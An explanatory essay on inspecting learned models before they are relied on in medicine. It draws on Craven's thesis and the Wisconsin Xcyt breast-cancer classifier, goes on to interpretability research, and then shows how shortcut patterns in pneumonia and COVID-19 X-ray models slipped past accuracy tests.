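# Inspecting learned models to validate them in medical diagnosis and other positions of trust

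## The claim and the breast-cancer system it was made about

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that work out rules from examples. In medicine, the examples are usually past patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed, and the rule helps diagnose new patients. Such a rule, called a *learned model*, can be short enough to fit on an index card or contain so many numbers that nobody can follow how they combine. Inspecting a learned model means examining it to work out how it reaches its answers. Many researchers think someone should do this before doctors rely on the model. Others think good results on new patients are enough evidence.

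*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996), a doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, makes an early, brief case for inspecting learned models. Craven wrote that users gain confidence in a learning system by finding out how it decides, and that this matters most when the system is in a position of trust. His example was medical diagnosis, and he cited Xcyt, a breast-cancer program that doctors were using at the university's hospital.

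### Learning from examples

Suppose a program must learn to tell malignant breast lumps from benign ones. Each past patient supplies a *training example*, which Craven writes as a pair (x, y), where x is a list of measurements, called *features*, and y is the known answer. The program has to build a function f such that f(x) gives the right y for new patients. When the possible answers form a fixed set of classes, such as benign and malignant, the learned model is called a *classifier*. Older texts, including Craven's, also call a learned model a *hypothesis*.

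Infinitely many functions fit any given set of examples, so every learning method has to favour some kinds of function over others, and some kinds are much easier for a person to read. Craven draws a made-up *decision tree* for heart disease. It first checks the resting electrocardiogram and, depending on the result, may then check the patient's sex or whether cholesterol is above 200, until it reaches "disease" or "okay". Anyone can follow these steps. A *neural network* for the same job passes the features through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and squashes the total into a fixed range. A person can read the weights, but most of the units in the middle correspond to nothing a cardiologist has a word for. Neural networks still predicted better than trees on some problems, and most of Craven's thesis is about resolving this conflict between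 accuracy and readability. His algorithm, Trepan, builds a readable tree that imitates a trained network.

A model's score on its training examples is a poor guide to how it will do on new patients, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the cases it learned from. Researchers therefore keep some cases back as a *test set* and measure *test accuracy*, the share of those cases that the model gets right. When they have few cases to spare, they use *cross-validation*. In the tenfold version, they split the patients into ten roughly equal groups, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been tested once. They then average the ten scores to estimate how accurate the model will be on new patients.

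### Craven's passage on validation

Craven names accuracy and comprehensibility as two of the criteria people most often use to judge a learned model. By comprehensibility he means how easily a person can inspect and understand the model, and he gives five reasons for caring about it. The one about trust, headed "Validation", is three sentences long. He writes that people who rely on a learning system will often ask "how it arrives at its decisions" before they feel sure of its performance. When they do, it matters that somebody can inspect the learned hypothesis, especially in fields like medical diagnosis, where "the system occupies a position of trust".

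Validation here means gathering evidence that a model is fit for a stated use, by testing it, inspecting it or both. It is broader than cross-validation. Craven does not define a position of trust, but the phrase can reasonably be read as a role in which other people act on a system's answers without being able to check each one, and bear the harm if the answers are wrong.

His other four reasons have less to do with trust. By reading a model, scientists may discover a new relationship in the data. They can also use it to explain single cases, which, Craven adds, doesn't require a complete description of the model. Studying a model may suggest better features and so raise its accuracy. Finally, some programs use data to correct a rough theory that experts wrote down, and the experts will want to read the corrections.

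The passage on validation offers no evidence for its claim. Craven moves directly from something users want to the importance of giving it to them, and leaves open whether inspecting the system makes their confidence better match its reliability.

The passage cites Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian (1994), *Machine learning techniques to diagnose breast cancer from image-processed nuclear features*. William Wolberg was a surgeon at Wisconsin, Olvi Mangasarian a computer scientist there, and Nick Street their student. Craven knew them well. Mangasarian sat on his thesis committee, and Craven thanks Street for reviewing his papers and attending his practice talks. The example is slightly odd for a thesis about unreadable neural networks, because the classifier in their system, Xcyt, is about as readable as a learned model can be. Craven cites it only as a case of medical diagnosis, but it is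 also a good example of what inspection can achieve when a model is easy to read.

### From the needle to thirty numbers

In the 1990s, each way of finding out whether a breast lump was cancer had a drawback. According to *Xcyt*, a 2000 book chapter by Street, mammography caught between 68% and 79% of cancers, while surgical biopsy caught close to all of them but required an operation. The middle option was fine-needle aspiration, in which a doctor draws a few cells out of the lump through a thin needle and somebody examines them under a microscope. *Xcyt* reports that reading these samples by eye caught between 65% and 98% of cancers. The Wisconsin team wanted a more objective method that would come close to the best results of human readers.

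Wolberg, a physician, had begun by scoring slides himself. He gave each sample a mark from 1 to 10 on nine characteristics, such as the thickness of the cell clumps and the uniformity of the nuclei, and a program learned from those marks to separate benign from malignant samples (Street, *Toward Automated Cancer Diagnosis*, technical report, 1991). Xcyt replaced the marks with measurements that a computer took from an image.

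*Computerized Diagnosis of Breast Fine-Needle Aspirates* (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1997) gives the fullest account of the procedure. The doctor passes the needle through the lump several times and collects a small drop of fluid. The drop goes between two glass slides, which are pulled apart horizontally to spread the cells. After the cells are fixed and stained, an operator looks for an area where the nuclei overlap as little as possible, and a video camera on the microscope captures it as a gray-scale image.

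The operator then uses a mouse to trace a rough outline around 10 to 20 nuclei. The program tightens each outline using a curve called a "snake", moving its points step by step to lower a score. The score rises when the curve has gaps, bends more or less sharply than a circle, or strays from the jump between dark and light at the edge of the nucleus. Straying from the edge counts most. The snake settles on the edge where it is visible and bridges blurred stretches with an arc, much as a person would. The tracing takes two to five minutes per slide, according to the project's web page at the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

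The program computes ten measurements for each nucleus. Radius and area give its size, and perimeter reflects both size and shape. Six more describe its shape: smoothness, concavity, the number of concave points, compactness (the perimeter squared, divided by the area), symmetry, and fractal dimension (how intricate the border is). The tenth, texture, is the variation in grey shade inside the nucleus. The program then summarises each measurement in three ways over all the traced nuclei, which gives thirty features per patient. The summaries are the mean, the standard error, and a "worst" value, which is the mean of the three largest values.

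### One plane and a probability

A sample's thirty features, x, define a point in thirty-dimensional space, and the learning step looks for a plane with the malignant points on one side and the benign points on the other. A list of weights w and a threshold θ define the plane. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score, w·x, and classifies the sample as malignant if the score is above θ.

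To find w and θ, the team used linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under linear constraints. Ideally, every malignant case would score at least θ + 1 and every benign case at most θ − 1, but the two groups usually overlap, so some cases fall short. The program picks w and θ to minimize the average shortfall among malignant cases plus the average shortfall among benign ones. If one side of the plane is still too mixed, the method can add more planes.

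The training set had 569 patients, 212 with cancer and 357 without. With all thirty features a single plane separates the two groups perfectly, as Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian (1995), in *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)*, report in their notes to the public release of the data. They did not use that plane, because simpler rules often do better on new cases. They searched instead through rules with one to four features and one to three planes, and the best had one plane and three features:

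w₁ × (worst area) + w₂ × (worst smoothness) + w₃ × (mean texture) > θ

The name "smoothness" is misleading. The program computes it from the differences in length between neighbouring radii, so a high value means a rough outline. The designers defined all the measurements so that higher values usually go with cancer. The rule is roughly that a sample looks more malignant the larger its largest nuclei are, the rougher its roughest outlines are, and the more uneven its shading is.

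A bare verdict of benign or malignant would treat a sample just over the line like one far beyond it. Xcyt therefore turns the distance from the plane into a probability. Street describes how. The team took the scores of all 569 training patients and laid them out along a line at right angles to the plane. They drew one smooth curve showing how densely the benign patients lie at each point of the line, and a second curve for the malignant patients. For a new patient the program finds the place on the line and compares the heights of the curves there. If f_M and f_B are the heights of the malignant and benign curves at score s, and p is the share of cancers one expects before looking at the slide, then by Bayes' rule

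P(malignant | s) = p·f_M(s) / [p·f_M(s) + (1 − p)·f_B(s)]

Suppose the malignant curve is three times as high as the benign one at the patient's score, and p is the share of cancers in the training set, about 37%. The probability of cancer is then 64%. Xcyt labelled any probability between 30% and 70% "suspicious", and the doctors recommended a surgical biopsy in those cases.

Patients saw these curves too. The doctor showed each woman the diagram with her own score, so that she could place it among hundreds of earlier cases, and Street compares this to an experienced physician drawing on years of practice. The web page describes this as letting her judge the "confidence" of her diagnosis, though Craven meant a different kind of confidence. The diagram gave her a good idea of how clear-cut her result was if her slide was like those used to produce the curves, but she could not tell from the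 diagram whether it was.

### The record on new patients

Tenfold cross-validation put the accuracy of the three-feature rule at 97.5%, while calling every lump benign would have been right 63% of the time. The 97.5% estimate may be too high. Thirty features yield nearly 32,000 combinations of four or fewer, the team used cross-validation to choose among the promising ones, and the best score out of many candidates tends to be partly luck. Testing the rule on new patients is a better check on this than any calculation.

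The 1994 paper that Craven cites reported 54 patients, all correctly diagnosed, though a system that misdiagnoses one patient in forty would have about one chance in four of getting all 54 right. *Computerized Breast Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis From Fine-Needle Aspirates* (Wolberg, Street and colleagues, 1995) extended the tally in May. *Computer-derived nuclear features distinguish malignant from benign breast cytology* (Wolberg, Street and colleagues, 1995) and *Breast Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis Via Linear Programming* (Mangasarian, Street and Wolberg, 1995) extended it again that summer.

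| Date | Source | New patients | Errors | "Suspicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1994 | Wolberg and colleagues | 54 | 0 | – |
| May 1995 | Wolberg and colleagues | 118 | 0 | – |
| July 1995 | Wolberg and colleagues | 128 | 0 | 9 |
| July–August 1995 | Mangasarian and colleagues | 131 | 0 | – |
| November 1995 | University of Wisconsin-Madison | 176 | 0 | 8 |
| March–April 1997 | Wolberg and colleagues | 192 | 4 | 11 |
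| 2000 | Street | 330 | 8 | 10 |

The 1997 paper reports 97.9% accuracy on 192 samples, with three false alarms and one missed cancer. All eleven equivocal samples were benign, but two of them fell on the malignant side of the plane and so count among the errors. The final diagnoses are fairly reliable, because tissue examination confirmed all 63 cancers and 33 of the benign lumps, and the other 96 benign lumps went a year without changing. By 2000 the accuracy was 97.6%, and Street's percentages imply four missed cancers and four false alarms.

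A run of 176 correct diagnoses is hard to reconcile with four errors in 192. The series of 192 patients (129 benign cases and 63 malignant) looks like the series of 176 (119 benign and 57 malignant) with sixteen patients added. If it is, all four errors must be among those last sixteen patients. If errors occur in random order, the odds against that are about 30,000 to one.

A change in how errors were counted is a more likely explanation. The July 1995 paper describes all its cases as correctly diagnosed, then adds that nine benign ones were "suspicious". Counted that way, the two errors in the equivocal band would not have been errors. The missed cancer was a lobular carcinoma in situ, an abnormal growth confined to the milk-producing lobules. The 1997 paper counts it as malignant, but *Indeterminate Fine-Needle Aspiration of the Breast*, a study from the same year by Teague, Wolberg and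 colleagues, including Street and Mangasarian, classes that condition as benign. This would leave one undoubted error, and a single error falling among the last sixteen patients is not surprising.

All this is conjecture, since neither the web page nor the 1997 paper explains the difference. But the number of suspicious cases falls from nine to eight while the number of patients rises, and later falls from eleven to ten. A running total cannot fall, so something in the counting or in the program must have changed. The 1997 figures deserve the most weight, because that paper gives the probabilities for all 192 samples, in bands, beside the final diagnoses. The perfect run is best left out of the case for Xcyt.

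### What a reader of the model can foresee

A rule this short takes a few minutes to inspect. Someone who knows cell biology can see that the diagnosis depends on the size, outline and shading of individual nuclei, and that all three are reasonable things to look at. They can also see that no feature records how the cells are arranged. A pathologist looks at how thick the clumps are, whether the cells at the edge of a clump stay attached to it, and whether the slide has intact single cells or only bare nuclei. Xcyt has none of this information, and the operator even picks an area where the nuclei overlap as little as possible.

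Street had pointed out part of the gap in 1991, before the system went into use. He wrote that a flat image loses detail, so "clump thickness can no longer be determined". The rule is therefore likely to miss cancers whose nuclei are small, even and smooth, and to raise false alarms over harmless growths whose nuclei look cancerous.

The 1997 errors fit this reasonably well. Wolberg and colleagues state that a reader at the microscope diagnosed all four samples correctly, using contextual features of the kind Xcyt does not measure. The missed cancer was lobular, and Teague and colleagues note that other researchers had already found that small nuclei, particularly in lobular carcinoma, cause problems for this type of analysis. But four errors are little evidence, and Wolberg and colleagues identify the tissue in only two of them.

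Teague and colleagues gave Xcyt a harder test on 56 samples that doctors at Vanderbilt University Hospital in Tennessee had been unable to classify as benign or malignant. They compared its results with surgical biopsies. Xcyt classified 42 samples (75%) correctly, using a cutoff of 0.3 that the researchers had chosen on those same samples. It missed five of the 19 cancers. Three of the five were low-grade tumours, and the paper illustrates one with small nuclei and even texture. The nine false alarms included a growth with "deceptively atypical" nuclei inside a normal lobule. Someone who had read the rule would expect both of these errors.

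The other two missed cancers were high-grade, and Xcyt had estimated their probability of malignancy at 0.01 and 0.02. Nothing in the plane explains these estimates. All five missed cancers were on slides that had been smeared by pulling the glass apart vertically, which may leave the cells in uneven layers. Some of the Vanderbilt slides were made this way, but the Wisconsin training slides had all been pulled apart horizontally. Studying the three weights would not reveal this difference. To foresee the problem, a person would have to know how the training slides were made and check whether the new ones were made the same way.

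Reading the rule can show a doctor which slides to look at twice, but only a count of cases can show how often the gap will matter. The older classifier used Wolberg's nine marks, including clump thickness, and diagnosed 97% of new cases correctly, according to the project's web page. Xcyt did about as well without clump thickness, so the nuclei are evidently enough for most lumps. Teague and colleagues also mention earlier work in which contextual features added little to computer diagnosis.

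In 1997 Wolberg and colleagues at Wisconsin proposed Xcyt as an adjunct to diagnosis by eye. Their results supported combining the two, because the human reader was right about all four samples that the computer got wrong, and the computer was right about a benign sample that the human reader had called malignant. In Madison the system did not quite hold a position of trust, because a doctor was looking at the same slides. It would come closer to holding one in a distant clinic without such a reader, and by 2000 Street was offering the program over the internet to hospitals anywhere. He insisted that a qualified physician make every medical decision, and that nobody trust predictions on samples prepared differently from the training samples. In 1997 the team had described Xcyt as validated for one investigator at one institution, and had advised that a system meant for several hospitals should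 learn from samples that several investigators had collected at different places.

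## What it means to inspect a learned model

Craven called what an inspector needs "comprehensibility", and he took his standard for it from Ryszard Michalski, who had been writing programs that learn rules from examples since the late 1960s. In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, Michalski (1983) proposed a "comprehensibility postulate", which Craven quotes in full. Under this postulate, a learning program should produce symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same cases. Each component of a description should make sense as a single "chunk" of information and translate directly into ordinary language.

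The postulate sets a standard for form, which a statement like "Large nuclei with rough outlines suggest cancer" meets but a table of network weights does not. But a model can be easy to check without resembling what an expert would write. Xcyt's formula is easy to follow, even though no pathologist diagnoses by adding up three weighted measurements. A description in perfect medical English could also be hard to check if it ran to four hundred pages.

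In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, a later paper, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues used the records of 286 patients to learn rules for predicting whether breast cancer would return after surgery. The full rules had 160 conditions. Keeping only the most representative clause for each of the two outcomes left seven conditions, and accuracy on held-out patients was no worse, at 68%. Five specialists averaged 64%. But on the harder task of finding where a tumour had started, the same cut lowered accuracy from 39% to 29%.

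A doctor could read the seven conditions in a minute and still not know how the program decides. If a patient satisfies neither clause, the program scores each one. It counts a satisfied condition as 1 and a failed one as a fraction, multiplies these values together, and weights the product by the share of training patients the clause covered. It then chooses the clause with the higher score. Michalski and colleagues acknowledged that the meaning of a concept can be divided between the written rule and the method of interpreting it, so an inspector has to read both.

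### A definition that can fail

Having people use a model is a more direct way to find out whether they understand it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. They distinguish comprehensibility from justifiability, which is whether a model agrees with existing knowledge, and from plausibility, which is whether people find it convincing. A model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered ones is absurd, but an inspector can see this only because the model is comprehensible.

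Plausibility is a poor substitute for either. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed 390 people pairs of rules, one short and one long, and asked which was more plausible. Across nearly 3,000 judgments, people showed no general preference for short rules, and in two of the four subject areas they leaned towards the longer ones. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) reports the opposite preference among 73 people who chose between solutions to combinatorial problems. Both studies measured preference, and a person can prefer a rule without being able to apply it.

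Inspectability, then, is the degree to which a competent person can examine a learned model and work out how it decides. Someone who has worked this out can answer three kinds of question correctly:

- What will the model answer for this patient?
- What would it answer if this measurement were different?
- Which patients, in general, get this answer?

The last question is the hardest, and it matters most for validation, because answering it can reveal a kind of patient nobody thought to test. The person inspecting the model may use a calculator or a search program, provided it works on the model itself and not on a simplified copy. How far a model can be inspected also depends on who is looking and how long they have. A doctor with ten minutes may be unable to inspect a model that a statistician can work through in a week.

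### The whole, the parts and the training

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three senses in which a model might be transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the answer in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For example, mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but Lipton noted that nobody could guarantee this for deep neural networks.

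These terms are still in use, though one of them has changed meaning. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), algorithmic transparency means that the calculation from input to output can be inspected. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term similarly and gives the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar past case and copies its answer.

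In Lipton's original sense, algorithmic transparency adds little to inspection. A procedure that provably finds the best plane through the training data will do so even when the data are misleading. Understanding the procedure tells a doctor how the model was produced, but not what it will do with the next patient. Simulatability and decomposability are separate abilities that both bear directly on the model's behavior. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured them with different questions, asking people what a formula would output and how it would behave as one variable changed.

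Lipton also denied that any type of model is intrinsically interpretable. A long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. How easily a person can inspect a decision tree therefore depends on how big it is and what it tests at each branch.

### Four things that are not inspection

**Publishing the code or the weights.** *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that people call a model a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because a company keeps it secret. Publishing a model removes only the secrecy. Whether the model is inspectable depends on what people can work out once they have access to it. Anyone the company lets see a secret three-feature formula can understand it easily, but a network with millions of weights is hard for everyone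 to understand even after it is published.

**Explaining one patient's result.** *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis* lists transparent knowledge and the ability to explain decisions as separate requirements for a medical system, and Kononenko's grades for seven learning methods show why. He rates two of the decision-tree programs "very good" on transparency and "good" on explanations. The naive Bayesian classifier, which adds up the evidence for and against each diagnosis, gets "good" on transparency and "very good" on explanations. Nearest-neighbour classifiers get "poor" on transparency and "acceptable" on explanations, presumably because a doctor can easily look at similar past patients but can't realistically read the whole archive.

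An explanation of one result covers only one patient, and the model may give the next patient the same answer for a different reason. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that most methods then available would at best produce explanations that are reliable locally but misleading about the model as a whole. When a separate method produces the explanation, it may also not accurately reflect how the model works.

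**Reporting a probability.** A model's probability comes from the same calculation as its verdict, so it has the same faults. Xcyt gave near-zero probabilities of malignancy for two of the cancers it missed at Vanderbilt, which would only have made a doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

**Describing the training data.** It is worth knowing who the patients were and how the hospital prepared their slides, as Xcyt's results on differently smeared slides suggest. But the same data can produce many different models, and a description of the data does not show which patterns a particular model relies on, so inspecting the model catches different faults than reading about its data.

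### How much people can follow

People who design interpretable models usually try to keep them small. The usual reason, given in *Literati* (2026) for a compact kind of decision tree, is that a person has a realistic chance of reconstructing a smaller model's predictions. Several experiments have tested how quickly that chance falls as models grow.

For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues paid 1,000 people online to run models by hand. They analysed the results of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had made a real effort. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum like Xcyt's, converted to a probability) and a neural network with three units in its hidden layer. The models used between two and five invented features, and the page set out the arithmetic for the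 regression and the network line by line. People first worked out the model's output for one case, then what the output would be if one input changed. Someone guessing would be right half the time on each question.

| Model | Given case right | Changed case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

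On the changed case, people's accuracy with the network could be explained by chance. Some spent more than half an hour simulating it. Slack and colleagues also counted the elementary operations each model needed. People took longer when there were more operations, but trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than about 100 operations. No tree or regression in the study needed that many, so people may have failed because of the number of operations or because of something else about networks.

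*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that longer rules slowed people down without making them noticeably less accurate. Subjects used sets of two, five or ten rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. An extra line added about one second, and a newly defined concept added about six. The accuracy result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers recruited 900 people and kept only the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by getting the practice questions right.

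Surprisingly, people were slower when a recurring idea had its own name and definition than when it was left unnamed in a longer line. This seems to conflict with Michalski's advice to build descriptions out of chunks. But the aliens' concepts were new to everyone, so the result may not apply to terms readers already know, such as "hypertension" for a cardiologist.

The most discouraging result comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which asked people to guess a model's price predictions for New York apartments. Some saw a two-feature formula with its weights, some saw an eight-feature one with its weights, and others saw only the predictions. The two formulas gave identical rounded predictions for the apartments the researchers compared. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, and those who saw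 the eight-feature formula guessed worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The researchers had not predicted this last result, but it appeared again when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower apartment prices.

None of these studies had doctors inspect a medical model, and a developer with a week can do far more than a paid participant with twenty minutes. But the tasks were easy. Slack and colleagues call their task a lower bound, because if people cannot work out a model's answer for one case, they cannot judge the whole model.

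### Four hard cases

In a balanced decision tree with a thousand nodes, any one patient passes through about nine yes-or-no questions. That takes roughly 30 operations, counted by Slack and colleagues' method, and most people can manage it. The whole tree is harder to follow. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes that a tree contains as many rules as it has end points, and this one has about 500. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) caps its trees at a depth of six to keep them readable, which allows at most 63 questions per tree.

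A developer could read five hundred rules in a little over eight hours, at a minute each, but nobody would remember them all, and rules for similar patients may be far apart in the tree. A search program could help by listing, for example, every path on which a patient with chest pain is sent home. The list would be exact because the program reads the tree itself. The tree is therefore easy to follow for one patient, and moderately inspectable as a whole for someone with time and tools.

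Computing one patient's score with a linear formula over ten thousand genes requires about 20,000 multiplications and additions, or five and a half hours of work at one per second. In principle, each part of the formula is still clear. If the reading for gene *i* rises by one unit, the score rises by that gene's weight, *wᵢ*, and nothing else changes.

The trouble is that a weight depends on which other features are in the formula. Lipton's example is the link between flu risk and vaccination, which can come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or infancy. Genes make this worse, because many of them rise and fall together. Suppose two genes always have the same reading, x. Then

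3x − 2x = 0.5x + 0.5x

and the weights (3, −2) and (0.5, 0.5) give every such patient the same score. Someone reading the first pair would conclude that the second gene protects against the disease. Someone reading the second pair would conclude that it contributes to it. With ten thousand weights and a few hundred training patients, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well. An inspector can say exactly what this formula does with a changed reading, but should be slow to draw any biology from it.

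A short rule list can still be hard to understand if its features are unreadable. Suppose a model consists of the single rule "if component 7 is above 0.3, malignant", where component 7 is a number that a neural network has computed from a scan. The rule is easy to apply, but nobody can say what component 7 measures. *Interpretability in ML* gives a real example, a decision tree only three levels deep that classifies images by the brightness of single pixels. The tree is about as short as it can be while remaining useful, yet it is still unclear why those pixels matter.

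*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's levels as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. This case is an exception, unless the definition of "simulatable" requires readable inputs. Validation does require them, because a doctor who does not know what component 7 measures cannot tell whether the rule is sensible. The one-line rule is the last step of an opaque model, so an inspector would have to start with the network.

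When a neural network's weights are public, anyone can read every one of them but can conclude almost nothing from doing so. A person doing one multiplication a second would need eleven days to use a million weights once, or about 32 years for a billion, and would then have one answer for one patient. As Craven warned, they still could not easily tell which features matter or how they interact.

Publishing the weights is still useful because it lets specialists begin an investigation. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most methods for studying the inside of a network need direct access to its weights and internal activity. But public weights do not make the network inspectable in the way a short formula is. Orgad and colleagues add that people outside the field often lack the expertise to use these methods, and that the findings can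 be as unhelpful to a developer as "layers 7 and 9 interact together".

### Who inspects, and what they can do about it

Developers are best placed to fix a fault, because they can remove a feature, collect better data or retrain the model, but they may not recognise one. A programmer who sees a large weight on a blood test may not know that it makes no medical sense. A doctor would know at once, but may never have looked at the model. Inspecting a medical model properly will often take both of them.

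A regulator can refuse approval, limit the model to certain patients or demand changes. Orgad and colleagues expect policymakers to work from summaries of the whole system, which would mean relying partly on someone else's inspection. Clinicians usually cannot alter the model, but they can decide when to overrule it. For example, a doctor who had read Xcyt's rule would know when to ask for a second reading. To make these decisions, clinicians need the findings in medical terms. Orgad and colleagues write that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and that a map of active pixels is not enough to show this.

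Patients are in the weakest position to inspect a model. They can check that it was given their correct age and test results, and ask whether a correction would change the answer. Slack and colleagues describe a defence lawyer doing much the same with a client's computer-generated risk score. These checks can expose an error in one case, but patients still rely on others to have examined the model as a whole.

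### The argument in four premises

Four premises would complete Craven's argument for inspection. If they all hold, a competent person should inspect a learned model before other people have to rely on it.

1. **Tests leave some dangerous faults hidden.** A model can do well on held-out patients and still be unsafe for some of the people it will meet. If good tests caught every such fault, inspection would be redundant.
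2. **Inspection of the model in use reveals some of them.** It need not reveal them all. But the inspector has to be looking at the model that will make the decisions, and has to be able to follow enough of it to notice what is wrong.
3. **People who inspect adjust their confidence correctly.** They should come away trusting a sound model more and a faulty one less, so that their confidence is warranted. Craven's claim about confidence depends on this premise more than on any other. A developer who finds a fault and repairs it helps patients whatever anyone else feels about the model, but a doctor who merely feels reassured after reading it may be worse off than before.
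4. **A position of trust makes this worth its cost.** Inspection takes experts' time, and insisting on a readable model may mean giving up some accuracy. The premise is that when people cannot check each answer and will suffer if it is wrong, the faults found are worth that price.

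## What accuracy tests show and what they leave hidden

The first premise in the argument for inspection is that tests miss some dangerous faults. Whether that is true depends on what a doctor can justifiably conclude from a good score. The 1994 test of Xcyt is a convenient first example because its numbers are small enough to work through by hand.

### What 54 correct diagnoses show

Of the 54 patients in Wolberg and colleagues' perfect run, 17 had cancer, 36 had benign lumps and one had atypia, in which cells look abnormal without being malignant. A short calculation shows how high Xcyt's true error rate could still have been. If a system gets a fraction e of patients wrong, its chance of getting n patients in a row right is (1 − e)ⁿ. A common way to set an upper limit is to find the error rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

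(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 54 patients the limit is about 5.4%, so a program that misdiagnosed one patient in twenty could quite possibly have produced this perfect score. The limit for missed cancers is higher, because only the 17 patients with cancer could have revealed one. With n = 17, the formula gives about 16%, or nearly one cancer in six. To bring that limit down to 1%, Xcyt would have had to diagnose 299 cancers without a miss. That would require testing about 950 people with the Wisconsin mix of patients, or about 30,000 in a screening clinic where one woman in a hundred had cancer.

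Testing more patients narrows this uncertainty, but both limits also apply only if future patients resemble the ones tested. The difficult Vanderbilt samples did not, and Xcyt missed 26% of the cancers among them, well above the 16% limit.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a held-out test as a kind of contract. It covers a model's average performance on future data from the same source as the training data, but not its performance on any particular group of patients or on data from anywhere else. A model can therefore score well despite a fault if the training and test data share a misleading pattern, or if the fault affects too few patients to noticeably change the average. Faults can also go undetected because many different models get the same score, and the test cannot show which of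 them will fail on data from other sources.

### X-rays that gave away the hospital

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, found one by testing neural networks for detecting pneumonia at a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

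A network trained to detect pneumonia on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The main reason seems to be that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without considering any signs of disease, gave an AUC of 0.861.

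Neural networks can easily tell NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai ones. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify an X-ray's source, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that contribute to a network's answer, highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right. But removing the tokens would not have hidden the source, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify it.

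Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the shortcut. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and changed how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
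| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the lowest score on the familiar sources had the highest score in Indiana. A developer choosing by the score on familiar sources would have picked the network that did worst of the five in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap between the columns is clear in every row except the balanced one.

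Using a model in only one hospital might not remove the problem. A network also correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards, where pneumonia was more common. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

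### COVID-19 and the letter in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and found that the training conditions were nearly the worst possible. In the first of two datasets, the 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections, however trivial, would predict the diagnosis perfectly.

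DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from this dataset and 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the model lost about half its advantage over chance. They expected a model trained on the Spanish images to do better, because its positive and negative cases came from the same region, but its AUC fell from 0.995 on images from the Spanish source to 0.70 on images from the first dataset.

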